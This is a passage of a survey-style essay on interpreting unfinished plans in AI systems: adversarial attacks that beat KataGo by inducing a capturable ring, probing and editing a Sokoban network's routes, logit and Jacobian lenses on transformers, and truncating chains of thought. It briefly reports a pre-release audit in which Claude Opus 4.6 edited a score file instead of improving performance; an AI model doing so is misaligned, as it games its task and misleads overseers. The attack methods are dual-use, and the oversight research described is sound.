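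Suppose, for example, that each side always has two moves and that a program has an independent 10% chance of misjudging who is winning in each position. In a lost position, both moves lead to a win for the opponent, so a program that looks one move ahead will think the position is won if it misjudges either resulting position, which happens 19% of the time. If exactly one move wins, the program misses the win only 9% of the time. Suppose also that about 62% of positions are won for the side to move, the proportion that stays constant from one depth to the next in such a game. Overall, the program is then wrong 10% of the time with no lookahead, 11.7% after looking one move ahead and 14.1% after two.

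This depends on errors being independent and on evaluations being no more accurate deeper in the tree. In real games, neighbouring positions tend to resemble each other, which is the most common explanation for why deeper search usually helps. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010) that the effect is strongest when there are many moves per turn, nearby positions differ a lot in value, and the evaluation takes only a few distinct values. They also found it in certain sub-games of chess and variants of the board game Kalah.

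Tuisov proves that for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, one more computation never has negative expected value, since the reasoner could always ignore the result. The proof doesn't apply to minimax, which treats each noisy evaluation as exact, so any error may be selected. An overseer therefore can't assume that a later reading of a real program is better without knowing how the program combines its evidence.

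### KataGo and the encircled group

KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary specifically to beat it. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it can beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding and capturing the ring.

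KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. In some games it swung wildly before collapsing. The adversary's estimates for the same games changed more slowly and were less confident.

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. The adversary played the strongest KataGo network of the time and won all 1,000 games when KataGo didn't search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits per move and 72% of another 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With so few games, the true win rates at these last two settings could easily be equal.

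A profile measured on KataGo's ordinary games would have missed this, just as tests on typical data would have shown almost nothing wrong with Li and Teng's altered predictor. KataGo's predictions were much less accurate in the games it lost to the adversary than in games against itself, until about 40 or 50 moves from the end. Wang and colleagues compared a ring position with a nearly identical one where changing a single stone broke the ring, and found strong differences in a few channels at layer 26 of the network. An outside reader could perhaps use such a signal, even though KataGo's win estimate did not reflect the danger.

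In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games against the new networks, but after further training it regained much of its success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked newer networks that had trained on more of these positions. They also built their own defence by alternating nine rounds of training between KataGo and an adversary. The table gives results for attackers trained against each network or a closely related one.

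| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, undefended | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
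| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder, but as of June 2024 none of them withstood a freshly trained adversary. One attack that didn't use a ring won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, although it worked less well against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, but ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program only plays opponents with the same weaknesses.

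## A recurrent network that plans in Sokoban

A Go program stores its unfinished plan in a search tree that its programmers designed, so an overseer knows where to look. A neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has no such tree or built-in planning algorithm, but researchers have found routes for the boxes in its hidden state. They have also tracked how these routes change several times per move and edited them to make the network act differently.

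### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. The agent gets 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 0.1 points for every step.

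Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the network by trial and error on such levels. "Model-free" means they gave it neither a model of the game's rules nor a procedure for looking ahead. The network has three layers, and each layer's hidden state is a grid laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. To update a square, a layer mainly combines the numbers there with those on neighbouring squares. All three layers run three times before each move, and each pass through them is called a *tick*. The hidden state carries over between moves, so the network can build on its earlier work. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels from the easiest of three difficulty sets.

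### Holding the agent still

In a *thinking step*, the network receives the same board again and the experimenters discard the move it chooses. Guez and colleagues found that the agent solved considerably more levels when they added thinking steps at the start. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network, which solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels without thinking steps. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, to a little over 80%, and performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

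The extra time helps largely because the network is greedy by default. On levels that it failed without thinking steps but solved with six, the network without thinking steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the same work from the research group FAR AI, notes that being greedy may still be worthwhile, since solving fewer levels more quickly reduces the total penalty for steps.

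The agent sometimes gains time on its own by pacing, or walking in a circle without touching a box. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and giving the agent six thinking steps removes about 75% of the early ones. Versions of the network trained with the option to stand still, which was penalized less than moving, stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent pacing or standing still hardly changed. Pacing is therefore probably a learned way to get more computation, and an overseer could treat it as an outward sign that the plan isn't ready.

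A commenter on the FAR AI post asked whether the network uses the time to look ahead. It might instead be analysing the current board more thoroughly, as a deeper network without memory could. Success rates can't distinguish the two, so researchers had to examine the hidden state.

### Reading a route square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, worked on this problem at the same time as Taufeeque's group, which adapted some of their probe designs. The box probe from Bush's group predicts, for each square, which way the agent will next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. A second probe predicts which way the agent itself will next step onto the square. To label the training examples, they let the agent play to the end and recorded what it did.

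The probe has little capacity to compute a route itself, because it reads only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square and has only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible outputs. Applying it to every square produces a board of arrows that usually join into a route from each box to a target. Letting the probe read the neighbouring squares as well barely improved its predictions, so most of what the network represents about a square is stored at that square.

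The 2024 study tested a similar probe, which read all three layers at once, on hard levels. Its box predictions had an F1 score of 86.4%, excluding the first five steps of each level. F1 combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual cases that the probe caught. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Taufeeque and colleagues also plotted the plan's accuracy and length after each tick, measuring length by the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes. Accuracy starts low and rises rapidly over the thinking steps, and the chains grow longer. Both increase even between the three ticks of a single step. The plan also improves during ordinary play, and faster when the agent is pacing. The table compares pacing on hard levels with other moments equally far into a level.

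| | Pacing | Not pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan accuracy (F1) at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in accuracy per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

Bush and colleagues confirmed the trend in their own network. They held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, and the plans decoded from each of the three layers became more accurate over the 15 ticks.

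### A corridor that the first plan would block

Bush and colleagues designed some levels to make the network's first plan a bad one. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its far end. A second target is on the entrance square, with a second box beside it and the agent next to that box. In one level, the corridor is 14 squares long and the agent can immediately push the second box up onto the entrance target. This earns a point but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the box at the far end.

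After the third tick, when the agent would normally have to move, the decoded plan is to step up and push the second box into the entrance. Without thinking steps, the agent does this and fails the level. If the researchers give it thinking steps by holding it still, a path for the agent grows backwards from the far box towards the entrance. Once the path reaches the entrance target, the plan requires the agent to walk over the square that the second box was about to fill. The plan then changes to pushing that box to the right and going into the corridor. With five thinking steps, the agent solves the level.

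The agent needed more thinking steps when corridors were longer. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed none when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6, two at 10 and three at 14. We would expect this if the network has to extend a path along the whole corridor before the path can affect the first push. This partly answers the commenter's question, because the extra ticks extend a route that the agent later follows.

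### Writing a plan into the state

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses what the probe reads. The probe uses 32 weights to recognise an answer such as "left". They added these weights to the numbers at a chosen square, which pushes the state towards that answer. They did this in levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one.

At every step, they wrote "never" on the squares of the short route. They also wrote an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors of similar size from untrained probes. They used 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs.

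| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, control | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control figures vary a lot between the five random probes, with standard deviations above 30 points for the agent's path. Some random vectors must therefore have diverted the agent quite often, perhaps because many kinds of disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The result is clearest for box routes in layer 3, where the control almost never worked.

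Bush and colleagues also helped the agent, which is more impressive than misleading it. They built 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps, and wrote in a single arrow for the agent's step onto the entrance square, which the backward path would have reached given more time. This was highly successful in layer 2, letting the agent solve levels it otherwise always failed. Writing in the correct push for the box did no better than the control in layer 2, but in layer 3 it worked much better than the agent's arrow. They suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3.

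Taufeeque's 2024 study was a harder test, using standard hard levels instead of purpose-built ones. When the researchers changed the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the new direction 49.3% of the time. In many of the failures, the new push would have left the box obviously stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. When they changed the agent's own planned path instead, the equivalent figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. After the researchers stopped editing, the network usually found and followed a better plan than the one they had written in.

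### How routes grow, compete and disappear

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later examined the network's weights instead of using probes (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square on the board, one for each of its 32 *channels*. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry the plan. Many of these stand for a single direction, so a high value at a square means a box there will move that way.

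The connections between neighbouring squares extend these routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so an alternative can form. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

To test this account, the researchers erased the information that groups of channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 plan channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen plan channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only because there are more plan channels. The researchers also found the same main structures in four other networks they trained separately.

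Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when using the earlier probe. For the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The 2025 paper concludes that the probes found a predictive representation, not a causal one, because they also weighted channels that only correlate with the plan. The evidence for this is strong for the agent's path, but for boxes the margins of error overlap, so the earlier probe still seems to be a good guide there.

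By studying the weights, the group also found something that the probes had missed. In 2024, they had found no evidence that the network holds several plans at once. In 2025, they built a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at the first step, with similar strength at the box's square, and the network settled on one only at the second step. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. A probe that gives one direction per square would have shown a single plan before the network had chosen one.

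The network sometimes chooses the worse route. In another level, the researchers started it with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one. The network normally chooses short routes only because they take fewer ticks to complete.

### What "it plans to push the box left" means at step 2

Suppose a probe at step 2 shows an arrow for pushing a box left, but by step 6 the arrow points up. The first reading may still have been correct. If the agent had been forced to act at step 2 while standing beside the box, it would probably have pushed left, just as the agent at the corridor pushes the box into the entrance when it gets no extra time. The intervention results support this, because they show that the agent acts on these arrows.

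The reading was wrong as a forecast, though. The two are easy to confuse because the researchers trained the probe on what the agent eventually did. An overseer who wants a forecast should measure how often arrows at step 2 turn out to be right. The 86.4% figure would mislead them because it leaves out the first five steps.

"It plans to push the box left" can therefore mean that the state contains a route starting with that push, and that the agent will follow it if it has to act now. The agent isn't necessarily committed to that route, though some routes do seem to resist change. In five examples, Bush and colleagues removed a wall after the level started, which opened a shortcut. The network switched to the shortcut in three and kept its old route in two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished, but nobody has found a signal that an overseer could use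 to identify them.

This reading is unusually reliable, partly because the board is fully visible and the rules are fixed. An overseer can check whether a decoded route is possible, whether it would block another box, and whether the agent later followed it. The hidden state also has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for each part of the plan and could use a very simple probe.

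Language models have no such layout. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language-model agent finding its way across a grid, and used a small transformer to decode the agent's whole plan from a fixed set of activations. The decoder predicted all the steps at once, because a decoder that predicts them one by one can construct its own plan from its early guesses.

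An overseer also has to guess what kind of plan to look for. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a trained Sokoban network to a team of AI agents without web access and asked whether it forms internal plans. On average, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper. They did better on probing than on interventions, and missed that the network plans from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered 6% to 19%, apparently because they chose early on to probe for unsuitable things. The original paper may have been in the models' training data, but the systems that did badly used some of the same models, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

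## The layers of a transformer read as successive drafts

The last step of every language model translates its final hidden state, which has no board-like layout, into a choice of next token. Researchers have also applied this step to the hidden states of earlier layers and read the results as drafts of the answer.

### A running total

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer holds one vector for each token of its input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors and adds something to each of them:

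h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ, earlier positions).

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after ℓ layers, and F_ℓ is what the next layer adds. Part of it comes from *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and part from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer L, the model computes

probabilities of the next token = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L)).

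The norm step rescales the vector. Multiplying the rescaled vector by W_U, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, gives every token a score, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

The final state h_L is h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add. Both have the same number of entries, so an overseer can feed h_ℓ to the final step and see what the model would answer if it stopped there. The model runs through all its layers before writing each token, including each token of a written chain of thought.

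### Three substitutes for the missing layers

A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in 2020. It applies the final step directly to an intermediate state:

softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)).

The method skips the remaining layers. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) describes the output as what the model would predict if later layers added nothing more. The method works well near the end of the network but poorly in the middle. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) attributes the poor results to middle layers holding their content in a rotated frame, which the final step decodes incorrectly.

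Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for this in 2023 with the *tuned lens*:

softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

For each layer ℓ, the tuned lens fits a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ that transform the layer's hidden state so that it decodes to a prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. This transformation is a linear approximation of what the skipped later layers would have done.

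Anthropic published the *Jacobian lens* in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives how far each number in the final state moves when someone nudges each number in the state at layer ℓ. They average these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final, t′} / ∂h_{ℓ, t},

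lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The average covers a thousand prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. A word therefore ranks highly if the state makes the model more likely to output it now or later, across many contexts. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the logit lens as tracing predictions and the Jacobian lens as decoding dispositions.

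Both newer lenses replace the later layers with a linear map, but one fits the map to the model's predictions by regression, while the other computes it from the slopes of the model's output. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains that a fitted map also captures whatever usually accompanies a concept. Suppose the final score for "red" is twice the strength of feature B, while feature A has no effect on it but appears at the same strength as B in every training text. A regression can't separate their effects and may split the weight equally between them. But nudging A alone leaves the score unchanged, so the slope for A is zero.

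Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step is "Mars". They number layers by percentage of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards. An overseer looking for the point of commitment would place it at layer 38 with the tuned lens and later with the other two, even though all three lenses read the same run.

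In another test, on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the steps best on all six, and the tuned lens recovered almost none on two of them. But the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next word at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network. The tuned lens's output is closer to a forecast of the next word, while the Jacobian lens's output is closer to a list of decodable content.

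### Right answers that later layers suppress

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens to study how models process prompts that contain false examples. They gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, and then a new item to classify. In some prompts, they systematically swapped the labels. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the item's true label.

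Accuracy tended to rise from layer to layer when the examples were correct, but when their labels were swapped, it followed a similar course at first and then fell. In the model GPT-J, accuracy in the two cases diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets for three models, with and without their late layers.

| Model | Swapped labels, whole model | Swapped labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, whole model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
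|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The improvement is large for GPT-J, but for GPT-NeoX it is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads worked about as well as removing the entire late layers. Halawi and colleagues found heads there that attend to earlier examples resembling the new item and copy their false labels. Removing five such heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false prompts.

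They conjecture that the model knows the right answer and imitates the wrong one. Another explanation fits the results with swapped labels just as well. Forty consistent examples are good evidence that this prompt uses "positive" to mean negative, so a layer that follows them may be doing the task as set. The middle layers would then be right by the ordinary meaning of the words only because they had not yet used the example labels. But this doesn't explain the results with random labels, where earlier labels don't help predict the next one and stopping early still gave better answers.

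*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in prompts without misleading examples. Datta and colleagues asked small open models how many times a letter occurs in a word, using words for which the correct answers one, two and three were equally common. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word. Yet linear probes recovered information about the letters from early and middle layers. Datta and colleagues then copied internal states between runs and traced part of the failure to a few components in the last two layers that lower the probability of the correct count. These copying experiments are better evidence than the probes that the model was discarding an answer.

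### Leela's changing choice of move

In chess, anyone can check which draft was right. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally uses tree search, like the Go programs, but researchers have studied its network separately. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024), the network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. In a single pass, it assigns a probability to every legal move.

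In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) built a logit lens for Leela. Leela normalises its vectors after each addition, so they could not apply the final step directly to an intermediate layer's vectors. Instead, they zeroed everything that later layers would add and kept the normalisation. They then entered each layer in a tournament as a separate player, using the moves decoded from that layer.

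| Moves taken from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Whole network | 2,268 |

The drafts get steadily better at chess without steadily approaching the final choice. The ranking of moves at a middle layer has almost no correlation with the final ranking, and the probabilities are about as spread out in the middle as at the end. So the network reorders the moves late in the computation instead of gradually concentrating probability on one of them. In one puzzle, where the right move is a knight sacrifice that forces checkmate, the earliest readouts rank queen moves highest. Early layers then rank captures highest, layer 9 a check, and layer 12 a quiet rook move. The knight sacrifice ranks first only in the final output.

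Leela sometimes solves a puzzle at a middle layer but gets it wrong in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filters. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. Leela's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles.

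With 14 earlier drafts to search, the right move must have appeared by chance in some of these puzzles. But a puzzle was selected only if the full network also gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the solution, once the earlier ones had been played. The network also represented those later moves internally, and disturbing these representations lowered the probability of the right first move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned bias toward safe play was making the late layers override the solution. When they pushed the internal states away from concepts such as king safety, the network chose the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

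An overseer who doesn't already have the solution can't tell which draft to trust. Always playing layer 13's move would give a player about 600 points weaker than the full network. GPT-J also loses a little accuracy without its late layers when the examples in its prompt are correct.

### Unspoken concepts in the middle layers

The Jacobian lens gives different kinds of readouts in three groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they contain concepts that may not appear in the prompt or the reply and often persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, which Gurnee and colleagues call "motor" layers by analogy with the parts of the brain that control movement, the readouts switch to the next word.

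In the middle layers, the drafts can follow the order of the calculation. Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reaches the top of the readout at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. An overseer who took the middle of this computation as a provisional answer would report 21, a correct subtotal that was never a candidate for the answer.

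To test whether later layers use these concepts, the researchers swapped one for another. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to think of a spider without naming it. They measured how much of the hidden state lay along the lens's vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with one unspoken step, such swaps made the new concept's answer the top-ranked one 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

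Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, "8", so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8". If the "spider" vector already contained some "8", and swapping it edited the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Another experiment tested whether the lens had found the part of the state that most affects the answer. The researchers identified each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply it. They split this representation into the part that a combination of 25 lens vectors could reproduce, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the first part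 at later layers.

A concept can also appear in the readout without affecting the output. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

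The lens can still give an overseer something to investigate. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a pre-release audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model wrote the false figures. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim the lens would catch every such plan. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass the concepts the lens reads, as the Spanish continuation did.

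The lens also has only one vector per token. "Prompt injection" appears as two words that a reader must put together, and "blackmail" has no vector of its own because the model splits it into several tokens. The list doesn't show how its items relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to different thoughts. Oskin found a related limit in a transformer built to have easily readable units. Most of its feed-forward units responded selectively to some feature of the text, but only about half produced output that a lens could match to a category of words. The concepts that the lens couldn't name were mostly abstract. Gurnee and colleagues have built vectors for about 12,700 common words, including ones that span several tokens, but the method shares some of the tuned lens's faults.

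Nanda's group tried to reproduce the results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and confirmed several of them, though the regions were less distinct and the effects often weaker. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate result, so the group did not reproduce the best evidence that models use intermediate results. Nanda is still convinced by the central claim that models keep these results in a kind of working memory.

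### The comparison with conscious access

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the *global neuronal workspace* theory of consciousness. On this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts they find with their lens play a similar role in Claude.

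Dehaene and colleagues see close parallels with the brain's workspace, because the model can report these concepts, use them for many tasks, and hold only a limited number at once. But they point out that the brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, while a standard transformer runs each layer once per token. Successive layers might stand in for successive moments, since they compute in order, and some models run the same layers repeatedly.

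They also asked for evidence of *ignition*, the sudden shift by which a faint stimulus either becomes conscious or fades. In response, Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment that replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two, say 60% France and 40% China, and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state varied smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. This was measured directly from the hidden states, so it is evidence independent of the lens that something changes at that depth. In these examples, an overseer who claimed at layer 20 that the model had read the word as "France" would be wrong, because the model had not yet settled on either country.

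None of this settles whether the model has experiences, and attributing an unfinished belief to it doesn't require an answer.

### A case with a known right belief

Lens studies usually have no independent record of what the model ought to believe at each point. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, avoided this problem by training transformers on an artificial source for which researchers can calculate the correct probabilities. The source is a *hidden Markov model*, which moves at random between a few hidden states and outputs a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols.

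For example, suppose a source has hidden states A, B and C. In each state, it prints that state's letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. After printing, it stays in the same state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other states 5% of the time. Suppose all three states are equally likely at the start and the first letter is "a". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source was in A when it printed is 80%. After allowing for a possible move, the right belief about its present state is 73% for A and 13.5% each for B and C. The next letter should be "a" with probability 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 61%.

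Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, so each sequence of symbols corresponds to one point. For Mess3, the three-state source that Shai and colleagues used, these points form a fractal. The researchers recorded the trained transformer's hidden states for all inputs and looked for a linear map from those states to the triangle. The mapped states closely reproduced the fractal, and a closer match went with better prediction. A linear map can't do the division in Bayes' rule, so the network must have done most of the computation itself.

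An overseer could fit such a map at each layer to find the first one from which the right belief can be read. These maps would also be a good test of the lenses. If a map recovered the right belief from a layer where the logit lens gave only noise, the lens must have missed information that the layer contained. But the map is still a probe, so only an intervention could show that later layers use the information it recovers. The method also needs a source with a known structure, which ordinary text doesn't have.

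### Whether a lens reads the layer or itself

One objection is that the model never answers from an intermediate layer. On this view, a lens produces its own translation of the hidden state, so its output should not be treated as the layer's own prediction.

Sandmann and colleagues note that in transformers that normalise before each step, as most current ones do, the logit lens readout at layer k equals the output of the same network with every layer after k set to zero. The readout does describe a real computation, but nobody trained that shortened network to answer questions, whereas a Go program's designers built it to be interrupted. The final step may never have received this kind of vector in training, so a wrong answer at layer 10 might mean that the draft was wrong or only that the final step decoded it badly.

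The objection is strongest against the tuned lens in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's matrix does almost nothing in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the lens's advantage over the logit lens there comes from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, so an accurate-looking readout mostly reflects which words are common. The tuned lens may be more useful in later layers, since in Oskin's model it revealed the computation behind a word several layers before the logit lens did.

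Another reason for caution is that a lens's output can carry a lot of information that has no bearing on the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, and followed only the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" through the layers. From these scores alone, probes could recover much about the pictures that the questions had not mentioned.

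The swaps answer the objection well, but only in part. If exchanging "spider" and "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, later layers are using the state in much the way the lens translates it. This doesn't show that the model would have said "spider" if someone had stopped it at that point. The swap also failed in 30% of the Sonnet trials, most often where the original concept had been only weakly present, perhaps because the lens had the wrong vector for it.

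When the lens finds nothing readable in a layer, the layer may still contain something the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the first third of the network lacks such content or is too far from the output for an averaged slope to translate it.

Engineers have built some networks that answer from layer k when the input is easy, which saves computation. They usually do this by changing the training or adding a small output module at each possible exit. The readout at an exit is then a true interrupted answer, because the model would output it if it stopped there.

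## What a language model answers when its chain of thought is cut short

In *forced answering*, an overseer cuts off a model's chain of thought, marks the reasoning as finished and makes the model answer immediately. The overseer can do this after any sentence, without retraining the model. The answer is the model's own output, so nobody has to decode a hidden state. But the overseer has to add some text to get the answer, and the model may not have been trained to stop at that point.

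### Cutting the text after each step

Suppose a model answers a question q after writing the steps r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, where a step is usually a sentence. The overseer builds n + 1 inputs:

Xᵢ = q + r₁ … rᵢ + the marker that ends the reasoning + "Therefore, the final answer is".

X₀ contains no working and Xₙ contains all of it. For each input, the overseer records the model's answer and the probability the model gives it. In the earlier shop price example, the overseer would record a probability of 0.6 for $100 just after the model had calculated 100.

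In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short to test whether written reasoning influences a model's answer or merely accompanies it. They sampled 100 chains per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains averaged only four sentences. The researchers cut each one after every sentence and checked how often the model gave the same answer as it did after the full chain.

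The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning *post-hoc* if the model produces it after the conclusion is inevitable, and larger models seemed to do this more. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. If a forced answer never changes, the question may therefore just have been easy for the model. A changing answer doesn't show that the reasoning helped, either. On a set of logic questions, truncation changed the answer more than on any other task except algebra, yet the full chain raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

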